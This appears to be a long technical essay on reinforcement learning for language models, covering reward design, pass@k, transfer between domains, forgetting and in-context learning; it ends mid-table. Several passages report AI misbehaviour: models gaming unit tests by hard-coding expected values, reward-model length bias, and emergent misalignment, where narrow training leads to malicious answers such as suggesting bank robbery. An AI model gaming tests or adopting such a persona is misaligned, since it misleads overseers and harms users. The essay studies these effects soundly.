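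In his December review of the year, *2025 LLM Year in Review*, Karpathy (2025) described verifiable rewards as the major addition to language model training. He wrote that models trained on mathematics and code puzzles develop strategies that look like reasoning to people, such as breaking a problem into intermediate calculations. According to him, capability rises sharply in and around the domains where a program can check the answers. In an April 2026 talk that Dubach reports, he said that "you fly" on tasks that reinforcement learning covered and that "you're going to struggle" outside the data distribution.

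Recent progress in mathematics fits this summary well, though the summary comes from an experienced practitioner and not an experiment. Patel (2026) recalls in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that in 2023 models could not reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2025, AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in autumn 2026 it solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. Patel adds that progress has favoured the parts of mathematics where results are easiest to verify, such as finding counterexamples, over inventing new theories.

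Comparing tasks within mathematics is useful because the model and its general knowledge of the subject stay the same. However, some of the apparent gap may reflect how quickly people can notice a success, since a counterexample is easy to recognise once found, while mathematicians may need years to decide whether a new theory is valuable.

In June 2026, Patel argued in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* that being able to repeat a task in bulk, which he calls grindability, matters as much as being able to check it. His main example is computer use, in which a model operates ordinary websites and programs. It is easy to check whether a model ordered the right item, yet models were improving much more slowly at computer use than at coding. A developer can give a thousand agents identical copies of the software for a coding task, but Amazon would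 detect and block a thousand agents practising on its checkout page.

Developers can build copies of Gmail, Slack and other common applications, but this takes a lot of manual work. Patel expects rapid progress once models can write accurate copies themselves. Building a business or winning a court case is harder to practise. The result may take months or years, and nobody can rerun the same events a thousand times with small changes to find out which action made the difference.

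Patel also gives other reasons for the slow progress in computer use. Models see much less high-quality visual material in pretraining, and an hour of video takes up about a million tokens. Because the lag in this one domain has several possible causes, it doesn't establish how much repeatability contributes. Arithmetic supports the argument better. At a success rate of 1 in 1,000, a model needs about a thousand attempts for each success, which is feasible in a software container but impossible in a courtroom.

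### When a judge replaces the checker

No program can check whether an explanation is clear or a letter is tactful. For such tasks, developers collect people's choices between pairs of answers, train a second network to predict those choices, and use its scores as the reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, presents this as the older approach and automatic checking as the alternative for tasks with checkable outcomes. In the usual version, the second network, called a reward model, assigns each answer a score R, and the predicted probability that people prefer answer a to answer b is

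1 / (1 + e^(−(R(a) − R(b))))

A language model can also act as the judge and score answers directly.

Scores like these can take many values, so nearly every group of attempts contains differences to learn from, even if all the attempts are bad. This extends reinforcement learning to far more tasks, but it also lets the judge's quirks affect training. Suppose a judge gives two of eight essays 0.52 and the other six 0.50. Dividing by the standard deviation turns these scores into advantages of +1.73 and −0.58, the same as for two right answers and six wrong ones. If the judge gave the extra 0.02 for length, training pushes towards length as hard as it would push towards correctness. Without the division, the push would be much weaker, but a consistent preference for length would still add up over many steps.

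A guest on the Dwarkesh Podcast called people poor judges of which answer is better, biased towards length among other things, and described correct answers and passed unit tests as a much cleaner signal. The same guest warned that models also exploit unit tests, for example by finding out what values a test expects and writing them directly into the code. Automatic checkers reduce but do not eliminate the gap between what earns a reward and what the developer wants.

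### Environments that resemble the tests

Developers pretrain on nearly all the text they can get, so they make relatively few choices about the data, but they must choose or build each reinforcement learning environment. In his November 2025 interview with Patel, Sutskever said he had heard that all the companies have teams producing new environments. He suggested that these teams take inspiration, perhaps inadvertently, from the tests others will use to judge the finished model. If models also generalise poorly, this could explain why they do well on difficult tests but make basic mistakes in ordinary work.

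Sutskever offered this as a conjecture and gave no examples. He also suggested another explanation, that reinforcement learning makes models too single-minded. There is little public evidence about the companies' choices. Interconnects' *Crafting a good reasoning model* says that labs have worked out how to "hill climb" on certain tests, which could mean that they train on similar tasks or just that they use the tests to measure general progress.

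Open research is easier to examine. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, studied models that other researchers had trained on problems from GSM8K and MATH, two standard collections of math problems. They tested the models partly on other problems from the same collections. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, wanted to use past exams from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, as a test. Before training, they removed problems that duplicated those in the 2022 and 2023 exams from their training set, a public collection called DAPO-Math-17k.

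Training environments would resemble the tests to some extent even if nobody aimed at a high score. Tests marked by a program and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards both require problems with known answers, so they draw on the same competitions and exercise collections. Whether or not anyone intended it, a test that resembles the training environments mostly measures performance within the training distribution.

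### New ability or greater reliability

Because this training can only reinforce what a model already produces, researchers disagree about whether it creates new abilities or makes existing ones more reliable, an effect often called sharpening. Much of the evidence uses pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. For a single problem with a success rate of p per attempt, the expected value is

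pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A problem that a model solves once in 100 attempts adds very little to pass@1, but the model has a 92 percent chance of solving it within 256 attempts.

Training can therefore raise pass@1 while lowering pass@256. Suppose a model solves problem A in 20 percent of attempts and problem B in 1 percent, and training changes these rates to 90 percent and zero. Average pass@1 rises from 10.5 to 45 percent, but average pass@256 falls from 96 to 50 percent.

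Yue and colleagues found this pattern when they compared models of 7 to 32 billion parameters before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt (k = 1), but the original models caught up and overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, the original 32-billion-parameter model was ahead by about 9 percent at k = 128. In one training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 percent while pass@256 fell.

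They concluded that the trained models' reasoning abilities came from the original models and were limited by them. By contrast, distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's written solutions, produced a model that consistently beat its original version across the curve.

Lucky guesses can inflate pass@k when k is large. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one about 23 percent of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to the hardest AIME problems that the original model had solved. Excluding one ambiguous case, five of the six problems had at least one solution with sound reasoning. They found the same pattern on programming tasks, where guessing a program that passes every test is nearly impossible. So guessing is unlikely to explain the whole result. Their evidence that the trained models' solutions were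 already probable under the original model is weaker, because that analysis used only two AIME problems.

Yue and colleagues left open whether longer reinforcement learning would eventually enable a model to solve problems it couldn't solve before that training. *ProRL* (2025), by Mingjie Liu and colleagues, argues that it can, and Cai and colleagues cite the paper as evidence that longer, carefully controlled training expands the range of problems a model can solve.

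The effect also varies between models. Cai and colleagues trained five open models with ordinary reinforcement learning and found that pass@256 fell by half a percentage point on average, but there were large changes in both directions. One Llama model's score fell from 73.6 to 55.4 percent on a set of 500 mathematics problems, while Qwen3-8B's rose from 12.2 to 36.7 percent on the 2025 AIME.

### Many small improvements

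Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, explain how greater reliability can amount to a new ability. If a problem takes five steps and a model gets each step right 30 percent of the time, it gets all five right with probability 0.3⁵, or about 0.0024. Raising the success rate on each step to 70 percent gives 0.7⁵, or about 0.168. That is about seventy times as high, even though the model has learned no new kind of step.

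To test this, Wang and colleagues invented puzzles based on four algebraic systems and presented them as, for example, rotor settings or knitting instructions. They trained several models only on single operations, then tested them on chains of two to five. After training, the models succeeded at least one time in eight on 22.6 percent of the chains they had failed in all 128 attempts beforehand. Their average success rate on that 22.6 percent was about 60 percent.

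Wang and colleagues count this as new capability because they define a model as incapable of a task if exhaustive sampling finds no solution. But 128 attempts aren't exhaustive. A model that succeeds on 0.24 percent of attempts has a 27 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 128 attempts and a 91 percent chance in 1,000. So whether a model counts as having had the ability beforehand depends partly on how many attempts the researchers allow.

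For someone who wants one correct answer, the change is large whatever it is called, and it can be much larger in long tasks. If a task takes a thousand independent steps and each succeeds 99 percent of the time, the whole task succeeds about once in 23,000 attempts. At 99.99 percent per step, it succeeds about nine times in ten. Real systems can notice and correct some of their mistakes, so the steps aren't independent, but small gains in reliability can still make a long task feasible.

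### Getting past groups of zeros

Improving individual steps doesn't help if the model never tries a step that the solution requires. To address this, Cai and colleagues first had the model attempt each problem up to 256 times to find the ones it rarely or never solved. In each round, they trained the model on a teacher's worked solutions to about twenty of these problems, then resumed reinforcement learning. After three rounds, average pass@256 was 9.8 percentage points higher than the original models'.

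Across all five models, 538 test problems had gone unsolved in 256 attempts, and 226 of these became solvable. But 350 problems were unsolved afterward, not 312, so the models must have failed on 38 that they had originally solved. Since the teacher supplied new solution methods, the result doesn't show that reinforcement learning alone can find them. It fits Yue and colleagues' finding that distillation can extend the range of problems a model can solve, and it suggests that a few examples may be enough to give reinforcement learning new methods to strengthen.

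### Where in the text the gain lies

Zhang and colleagues examined which parts of an answer account for the gain from reinforcement learning. They compared a 4-billion-parameter model, whose accuracy on 120 AIME problems was 10.0 percent, with a copy trained with reinforcement learning, whose accuracy was 19.3 percent. They then had the original model write the answers, but wherever the two models' most probable next tokens differed, they inserted the trained model's choice. This replaced about 4 percent of tokens and recovered 90.5 percent of the gain. The answers also became almost twice as long, because each inserted token affects everything the model writes afterwards.

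The trained model's advantage evidently depends on choosing the right continuation at particular points. A method that makes the original model's probable answers more probable brought no consistent gain on the AIME problems, so training seems to do more than sharpen the original model's preferences. The trained model often writes "Wait" before checking its work, but a fixed rule that forced the original model to write it lowered accuracy to 4.5 percent.

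In a separate run with more attempts, the trained model's lead had gone by k = 256:

| | pass@1 | pass@16 | pass@64 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 10.3% | 31.0% | 43.3% | 61.6% |
| Trained model | 19.8% | 39.4% | 51.9% | 61.4% |
| Original model with the trained model's token where they differ | 19.0% | 41.7% | 54.7% | 67.5% |

The combination was nearly as accurate as the trained model on the first attempt and solved more problems than the trained model at k = 256. Its lead over the original model at k = 256 may be due to chance. The trained model's higher accuracy therefore didn't require its loss of variety. Zhang and colleagues caution that these results don't prove that training created new lines of reasoning, because a limited number of attempts can't reveal everything a model can write.

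Together, these experiments support a narrower version of the sharpening claim. Ordinary reinforcement learning can't reward a solution that never appears in the model's attempts, but it can improve steps that do appear until the model routinely solves problems that were practically out of reach. The experiments used fairly small open models, and Wang and colleagues trained theirs for only 100 training steps, so the results don't show how far much longer commercial training runs can go.

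Some skills get worse during training. As in pretraining, the objective is an average, so gains on many problems can outweigh losses on a few. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, the Llama and Gemma models improved greatly on operations they had been bad at but became noticeably worse at some they had already mastered, even though the training included them. The Qwen models lost much less of their existing skill.

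## What training in one domain does to the others

Skills that training leaves out have even less protection than those it includes, because the objective does not depend on them. Narrow training can still improve performance in other domains, and it can also change a model's behaviour in situations with no obvious connection to what it learned.

### Shared parameters

A language model uses the same parameters for every task, so a training step that improves its mathematics also changes, if only slightly, how it writes letters. Let L_A be the average error on the training task and L_B the average error on some other task. After one small step of gradient descent on A,

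change in L_B ≈ −η · (∇L_A · ∇L_B)

The dot product is positive if both tasks would push the parameters in similar directions, and then the error on B falls too, but if they push in opposite directions, B gets worse. Researchers call either effect transfer, a change in performance in one domain caused by training in another. The formula also covers behaviour that nobody regards as a task. For example, replacing L_B with the probability of a hostile reply gives the change in that probability.

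Training a network on mathematics can make it worse at writing letters, because both tasks rely on whatever the network uses to read a prompt. The parameter changes that improve each task are therefore not random directions, which would be almost exactly at right angles in a space with a billion dimensions and would barely affect each other. Even small effects add up over hundreds of steps. Later steps can repair the damage during pretraining, when errors on letters count towards the average, but training on mathematics alone gives those errors no weight, so nothing repairs it.

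### New rules for a card game

*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) compared supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model by imitation, with reinforcement learning (RL) on two tasks. In a card game, a model with 11 billion parameters had to combine the values of four cards to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test, and the prompt stated the rule. In a navigation task, the model learned to give directions as compass points and then had to use "left" and "right". Both methods started from the same model and used the same amount of computation.

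| Test | Before | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game in text, new card values | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Card game in pictures, new card values | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation in text, new direction words | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation in pictures, new direction words | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |
| Card game in pictures, red suits after training on black | 23.6% | 13.7% | 41.2% |
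| Navigation in pictures, other cities after training in New York | 16.7% | 11.1% | 77.8% |

The rows on new direction words measure single steps, which helps explain the high starting scores. The fall to 1.3 percent suggests that the imitation-trained model kept answering in compass points regardless of the instructions in the prompt. The scores in the last row are all multiples of one-eighteenth, so that test may have had only 18 routes.

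Reinforcement learning did better in every row, but its gains in the card game with new values were small. They also depended on retries during training, when a checker commented on each answer and the model could try again. The gain under the new rule was 6.0 points with up to ten tries and 0.5 with only one. Reinforcement learning also failed when it started directly from the base model, which rambled too much to earn rewards, and it could not fix a model that had already had too much imitation training.

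### From mathematics to other subjects

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested more than 20 open models that were good at mathematics and found that many had not improved in other domains. The training method predicted which models had improved. To check this, they trained a 14-billion-parameter model on mathematics alone, either by having it imitate a larger model's correct solutions or by reinforcement learning on the answers.

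| Test | Original | Imitation | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH500) | 60.4 | 85.0 | 87.8 |
| Science (GPQA) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| Truthfulness (HaluEval) | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 |

Both methods helped with science and planning. They differ mostly in the last three rows, and part of that difference may be stylistic. When a user asked for a resignation email, the imitation-trained model produced 158 tokens that the original model would have ranked differently, including many uses of "Wait" and "Hmm" from the mathematical solutions, compared with 14 such tokens from the other model. A model that writes out its reasoning where a test requires a short answer can score close to zero without having lost any knowledge.

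Later work has weakened the conclusion that imitation doesn't generalise. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) reproduced the poor transfer after one pass through the training data, then kept training for eight passes. Performance outside mathematics first dipped, with their 14-billion-parameter model near its lowest point after one pass, then recovered and passed the starting level. That model's score rose from 37.5 to 55.1 percent in programming and from 64.2 to 68.9 percent in following instructions.

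The content of the solutions mattered as well. Training on long solutions to a toy arithmetic game raised the same model's programming score to 43.8 percent, whereas training on lower-quality mathematical solutions cut it to 20.4 percent. Ren and colleagues think habits such as checking and backtracking carry over more than the mathematics itself does. Weaker models copied the length of the solutions but gained little.

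Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, point to a different imbalance, in the number of training examples. In a typical comparison, reinforcement learning uses eight attempts per problem while imitation uses one solution. When they gave imitation as many examples as reinforcement learning had used, about 138,000, it did as well on general reasoning. About 98,000 of these solutions had wrong final answers, but including them helped, perhaps because many of their steps were sound. Larger sets of solutions also contained more of the rarer methods.

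With the best mixture, imitation came out ahead. But 90 percent of that mixture came from a model already trained with reinforcement learning, so reinforcement learning was still needed. I think these results show that the training examples matter more than the formula that turns them into updates, and that reinforcement learning is a good way to produce suitable examples.

Transfer between two domains also depends on which one the model is trained on. In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), reinforcement learning on mathematics raised scores in all three other domains, by up to 25.9 points, while training on database queries lowered mathematics scores by 4.0 points. However, the benefit of training on mathematics may have little to do with mathematics itself. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) finds that reinforcement learning on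 ordinary chat requests, scored by a reward model, improves mathematics and code nearly as much as training on mathematics does. That would fit the view that such training mostly makes existing abilities more reliable.

### Agents in four environments

Results are less encouraging for agents, which have to act over many steps. In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model in one of four text environments and tested it in the other three. The environments were WebShop, a simulated online shop; Sokoban, a grid puzzle about pushing a box onto a target; ALFWorld, a simulated household with commands such as "open fridge"; and SciWorld, a simulated laboratory. Before reinforcement learning, a round of imitation gave the model some success in all four. Each reinforcement learning run lasted 150 training steps, and the researchers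 ran everything three times.

| Trained in | ALFWorld | WebShop | Sokoban | SciWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (starting model) | 21.9% | 38.3% | 14.1% | 18.0% |
| ALFWorld | 82.5% | 30.5% | 9.8% | 10.0% |
| WebShop | 17.0% | 67.0% | 9.0% | 13.8% |
| Sokoban | 20.0% | 34.0% | 49.8% | 13.0% |
| SciWorld | 19.8% | 35.8% | 12.0% | 38.2% |

Training in one environment greatly improved performance there and lowered it in every other. Liu and colleagues point out that training on Sokoban lowered performance in the laboratory less than training on household tasks did, although the household tasks look far more like laboratory work.

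They attribute the difference to two properties of the training environment. One is how much information each state contains, which they measured by the length of its description. Descriptions averaged about 1,600 characters in ALFWorld and about 3,100 in Sokoban. The other is how much planning the tasks need, which they measured by the average number of steps. A failed run counted as 50 steps, so this average partly reflects how often the starting model failed.

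Four environments are too few to establish such a pattern, and there is a simpler explanation. Training on ALFWorld produced the largest gain, so it may have hurt performance elsewhere more because it changed the model more. To test this, Liu and colleagues trained on Sokoban for twice as long, until the gain there exceeded ALFWorld's. The model still scored higher in WebShop than it did after ALFWorld training, at 36.9 percent against 30.5, but its laboratory score dropped to 9.7 percent, about the same as after ALFWorld training. The original advantage of Sokoban training in the laboratory therefore seems to come from the model having learned less, while the advantage in WebShop may be real.

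An experiment that changed only the amount of information gives better evidence. The researchers added irrelevant details, such as a wall being blue, to the descriptions in half of the training runs. Performance in other environments improved in 11 of 15 comparisons, stayed the same in one and fell in three. With the added details, performance in ALFWorld after training in WebShop rose from 17.0 to 25.8 percent, above the starting level. Practice at ignoring irrelevant text seems to help in many environments.

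Step-by-step reasoning also protected performance outside the training environment. When the model trained in ALFWorld without writing out its reasoning, its success rate in WebShop was 1.0 percent instead of 30.5 percent. Reasoning made much less difference in ALFWorld, and with another starting model, the version without reasoning did slightly better there (77 percent against 73 percent). Liu and colleagues suggest that a model that acts directly learns habits that work in only one environment. The models trained without reasoning were also tested without it, so part of the gap may come from the lack of reasoning during testing.

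The initial round of imitation, which included examples from WebShop but none from Sokoban, had mixed effects. With it, training in Sokoban lowered the model's WebShop performance by 4 points, compared with 19 points without it. But training in WebShop lowered Sokoban performance by 5 points with the imitation, compared with no drop without it.

### How far the outputs move

Losses like these are mild cases of catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses earlier abilities as it learns something new. Researchers have studied it since the 1980s. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) looked for a quantity that predicts how much a model will forget. They trained dozens of copies of a 3-billion-parameter language model on mathematics, science questions or software tool use, then tested them on unrelated tasks. Among copies that performed equally well on the new task, those trained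 by reinforcement learning had forgotten much less than those trained by imitation.

The best predictor was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the original model π₀ and the trained model π, averaged over prompts x from the new task:

E_x [ Σ_y π₀(y | x) · ln( π₀(y | x) / π(y | x) ) ]

This measure is zero if the model's outputs have not changed, and large if training has made the original model's common outputs improbable. Since it requires only prompts from the new task, a developer can track it during training without testing everything the model could do before.

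Shenfeld and colleagues studied the measure most closely in a small network that could recognise clothes and handwritten digits. They trained it further to tell even digits from odd ones, and counted any even label as correct for an even digit. Suppose the picture shows a 4. With invented numbers, two networks can be equally accurate while one has moved much further:

| | Probability of "4" | "8" | "9" | KL divergence |
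|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 60% | 20% | 20% | 0 |
| After reinforcement learning | 74% | 25% | 1% | 0.43 |
| After imitating examples that say "8" | 1% | 98% | 1% | 2.74 |

Reinforcement learning samples answers from the model and makes the correct ones more probable, so two correct answers, "4" and "8", keep their proportions. Researchers call this on-policy training because the model learns from its own current outputs. Imitation pulls the model towards whatever answers the examples contain, even if the model already had a good answer. Shenfeld and colleagues proved that, under simplifying assumptions, policy-gradient training ends at the fully successful policy closest to the original. The theorem measures closeness by the KL divergence with π and π₀ swapped, which predicted forgetting almost as well as the unswapped version.

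In the small network, the divergence accounted for 96 percent of the variation in forgetting across both methods, compared with 34 to 58 percent for measures of how far the parameters had moved. In the language models, it accounted for 71 percent. Two further experiments support the explanation. On science questions, training a model only to imitate its own correct answers caused about as little forgetting as full reinforcement learning, so the protection doesn't come from punishing wrong answers. And training the small network on correct labels calculated to be as close as possible to its original outputs caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did.

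*Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026) traces the damage to certain tokens in the examples a model is trained to imitate. The model gives these tokens a very low probability and a different token a high one. Leaving out the most extreme of them nearly eliminated forgetting. Such tokens are rare in text that the model generates itself.

### When reinforcement learning forgets

Shenfeld and colleagues say they cannot explain why a model's movement on the new task should damage its performance on old ones, and other studies find a weaker link between the two. In *Retaining by Doing* (2025), the correlation between divergence and forgetting was 0.52, so divergence accounted for only about 27 percent of the variation in forgetting. *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026), which uses another measure of distance, describes two models that had moved equally far, one of which kept 95 percent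 of its earlier performance and the other 83 percent.

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, argue that earlier tests understated how much models forget under reinforcement learning, because they used old or very similar tasks. They trained a model that handles images and text on five recent tasks in turn, including navigation, puzzles and financial charts. With GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, average accuracy fell from 59.3 percent just after the model learned each task to 48.5 percent at the end of the sequence. With imitation, it fell from 62.8 to 40.3 percent. The drop with GRPO was about half as large, but still substantial.

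Their explanation is that the relevant divergence is the one on the old tasks. They prove that the average reward on an old task can change by at most

B · √(H · D / 2)

where D is the average divergence per token on that task, H is the maximum number of tokens in an answer, and B is the range of the reward. The guarantee is loose. With answers of 1,000 tokens and a reward between 0 and 1, a divergence of just 0.0001 per token still allows a drop of 22 points. But it makes clear why a small divergence on the new task may not be enough, since the model can stay close to its old outputs there and drift elsewhere. Luo and colleagues then penalised changes to the parameters that had moved most during earlier tasks. Accuracy fell only from 69.7 to 67.3 percent, without any data from those tasks.

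In a counterexample from robotics, *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) reports that large pretrained robot models forgot little when they learned a series of tasks by reinforcement learning, but a great deal when they learned by imitation. Forgetting also returned when the model wasn't pretrained, or when training left out a technique that restricts how the parameters can change. On-policy training evidently helps prevent forgetting, but it isn't sufficient on its own.

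### Insecure code and unrelated questions

In early 2025, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on about 6,000 requests for Python code, paired with answers that contained security flaws. The model then sometimes gave malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. They called this emergent misalignment. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that how often it appears depends on the questions. The rate was 20 percent on eight questions that Betley and colleagues had selected for their interesting answers, and 6 percent on 48 questions they had fixed in advance.

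Training on secure code did not have this effect, so training on code in general doesn't cause it. Another control used practically the same insecure code but presented it as material for a security course. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), the broad misalignment then largely disappeared, so the flawed code can't be the whole cause. The effect seems to depend on what the code implies about whoever wrote it.

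Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other topics. Each set of bad advice caused broad misalignment, while the matching sets of good advice did not. When asked for ways to make money quickly, the model trained on bad car advice gave suggestions such as robbing a bank. Reinforcement learning that rewarded bad answers had a similar effect on a reasoning model. A reward carries very little information, so most of the malicious behaviour must have come from the model itself.

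### A change of character

The leading explanation is that pretraining teaches a model to imitate many kinds of character, and narrow training changes which kind it plays. Suppose a malicious character initially has a weight of 0.1 percent and writes insecure code without being asked half the time, while a helpful one does so 1 percent of the time. By Bayes' rule, each insecure example multiplies the odds of the malicious character by 50, which raises its weight to about 71 percent after two examples. If the code were requested for a security course, a helpful character would write it as readily as a malicious one, so the odds would stay the same. These numbers are invented, and gradient descent moves in much smaller steps, but the arithmetic accounts for both controls.

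Experiments on the models' internal activity support this. Wang and colleagues found a feature that responds to morally questionable characters in text and becomes more active in the misaligned models. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the trained models. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reports that four unrelated kinds of training used the same small set of internal directions, which existed before the training. Blocking these directions during training reduced misalignment from 27.7 percent to zero. Training on about 200 harmless examples was enough to undo the misalignment in Wang's model.

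This account is incomplete. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) traced such features to web pages about villains and domination, but training on those pages did not reliably cause misalignment. Training on the same content rewritten as questions and answers did, perhaps because the content describes how the assistant behaves only in that format. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that training also damages the model's ability to keep characters apart.

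### How common the effect is

Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the result in GPT-4o, but only two of 12 open models became misaligned in both of their training runs on insecure code. Those two models each have more than 200 billion parameters. On average, the models had acquired 93 percent of the skill of writing insecure code before any misalignment appeared, so stopping training early usually avoided it. Schreiber and Goldstein judged misalignment absent when a model showed no statistically significant difference from one trained on secure code, so they could have missed small effects. A model that resists insecure code may still become misaligned when trained on other data. They cite work in which Qwen3-32B showed no misalignment after training on insecure code but a misalignment rate of about 42 percent after training on bad medical advice.

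Training on harmless data can make a model less safe. Ren and colleagues trained models on correct mathematical solutions, and the models became more willing to answer harmful requests, sometimes justifying their answers with phrases such as "for educational purposes". The drop in safety was much smaller when the solutions omitted the reasoning, which suggests that the habit of reasoning at length had carried over from mathematics along with its benefits.

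All of this suggests that narrow training can have broad effects. How a model trained on Python requests answers questions about ruling the world depends on which change gradient descent finds to fit the code, and a general shift in character can be an easier change than a habit that applies only to Python. Adding other subjects can make the general shift more likely. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, spreading a fixed number of bad examples over more domains increased broad misalignment. A model could fit those examples by learning a separate bad habit for each domain, but a single malicious character fits them all.

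## What pushes the limit of competence outward

If training coverage limits competence, then changing that coverage should move the limit, and so should letting a system adapt during use. In CoinRun, moving the coin in a small share of the training levels was enough to make agents go after it. Tasks left out of training entirely are a harder test of this explanation.

### How many tasks it takes to learn a rule

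Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, trained small transformers on a problem whose best possible answer they could calculate. Each task is a hidden list of eight numbers, w. The prompt contains up to 16 examples, each made of a random input x and an output

y = w · x + noise

and the transformer has to predict every output from the examples before it. Researchers call this in-context learning. The network picks up a task from examples in its prompt, while its parameters stay the same.

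The researchers varied the number of different lists in pretraining, M, and then tested the transformers on new lists. Two strategies serve as yardsticks. One treats the M training tasks as the only tasks that exist and weights each by how well it fits the examples in the prompt. No strategy has a lower average error on the training tasks. The other is ridge regression, which estimates

ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹ Xᵀy

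where the rows of X are the example inputs, y holds their outputs, σ² is the variance of the noise, and I is the identity matrix. Ridge regression assumes only that the numbers in w follow a bell curve, and it is the best strategy for new tasks.

Suppose the only training tasks were lines with slopes of 1 and 3, and a new task has a slope of 1.8. Given ten examples with x = 1 and y = 1.8, and the noise level that Raventós and colleagues used, the strategy that considers only the training tasks favors a slope of 1 over 3 by about nine million to one. Ridge regression estimates 1.76. More examples from the new task would further raise the first strategy's odds on the wrong slope.

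With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformers behaved like the first strategy, doing very well on those tasks and badly on new ones. With more tasks, they behaved more like ridge regression. The threshold lay between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵ tasks (16,384 and 32,768). Just below it, more examples of the same tasks moved the network back towards the first strategy. Above it, more examples brought the network closer to ridge regression, and it solved new tasks about as well as ridge regression does.

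Coverage can't fully explain this, because the first strategy has the lower training error on both sides of the threshold. Something about the network or the way it learns must favour the general rule once the list of tasks is long. Limited memory probably plays a part, since a transformer with half as many layers switched to the general rule earlier, between 2¹¹ and 2¹² tasks. But the larger transformer also did better on new tasks than a version of the first strategy with deliberately blurred memories, so poor recall of the training tasks alone doesn't explain the result.

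The training tasks did not have to cover the space of possible tasks densely. When the researchers increased the length of each list from 8 numbers to 16 and then 32, the threshold only doubled each time, whereas dense coverage would have required exponentially more tasks. But every new task was still a linear rule drawn from the same bell curve, so the experiment is not evidence that the model would succeed on curved relationships. Raventós and colleagues also acknowledge that it is unclear what would count as one task in ordinary text, so nobody can say where the threshold lies for a chatbot.

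### Randomised worlds

A robot that learns in a simulator faces a distribution shift as soon as it leaves, since real friction, weights and lighting never quite match the simulated ones. In domain randomisation, the developer draws these properties at random for each training run, from ranges wide enough that the real world should resemble one more draw. The objective becomes an average over worlds,

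J(π) = E_ξ[ reward of π in world ξ ]

where π is the robot's policy (its rule for choosing actions) and ξ stands for the randomised properties. A policy can do well on this average by acting in a way that works in every world, or by inferring from the first few moments which world it is in. OpenAI's robot hand, which learned in simulation to manipulate a Rubik's Cube in 2019, relied on this method.

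The same idea works in simulations outside robotics. In *Large Language Models for Sequential Decision-Making*, Zhang, Aghaei and Saghafian (2026) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter language model to manage a store of energy. At each step the model either charges the store or works, and working yields a larger reward when the store is fuller. An action changes the energy level only with probability p, which the researchers drew at random between 0.5 and 1 for each of 3,200 training tasks. The prompt contained two example runs by an optimal player. The researchers then tested the model on values of p between 0.3 and 0.5, which were not used in training.

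| Steps per task | Reward lost, familiar p | Reward lost, unfamiliar p |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3% | 0% |
| 10 | 15% | 6% |
| 15 | 15% | 7% |

The losses are relative to optimal play. The model came closer to the optimum outside its training range than inside it. The researchers suggest that the new tasks may be easier, because the energy level changes less often when p is low. In a version with unreliable readings of the energy level, the model trained on readings that were right 80 percent of the time. When tested on readings that were right 60, 70 or 90 percent of the time, it lost around 10 percent at each level. These shifts are mild because each changes one number in an otherwise familiar problem.

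Someone has to choose what to randomise. If the simulator varies only friction and the real robot has a loose cable, the robot still lies outside the training distribution.

### Step-by-step reasoning under shift

Developers can also keep the training tasks the same and let the model break a new problem into familiar steps, as o1 did when it formed acronyms from second letters. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) tested the limits of this approach on models they had trained from scratch, so they knew exactly which steps and combinations of steps the training data contained.

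Their tasks apply two operations to a short string of letters. "Shift" replaces each letter with the one 13 places further along the alphabet, and "rotate" moves the first letter to the end. The models learned to write down the string after the first operation and then the final answer. On familiar combinations they were right 100 percent of the time. On new ones the results were odd:

| Combinations in training | Combination in the test | Intermediate string right | Final answer right |
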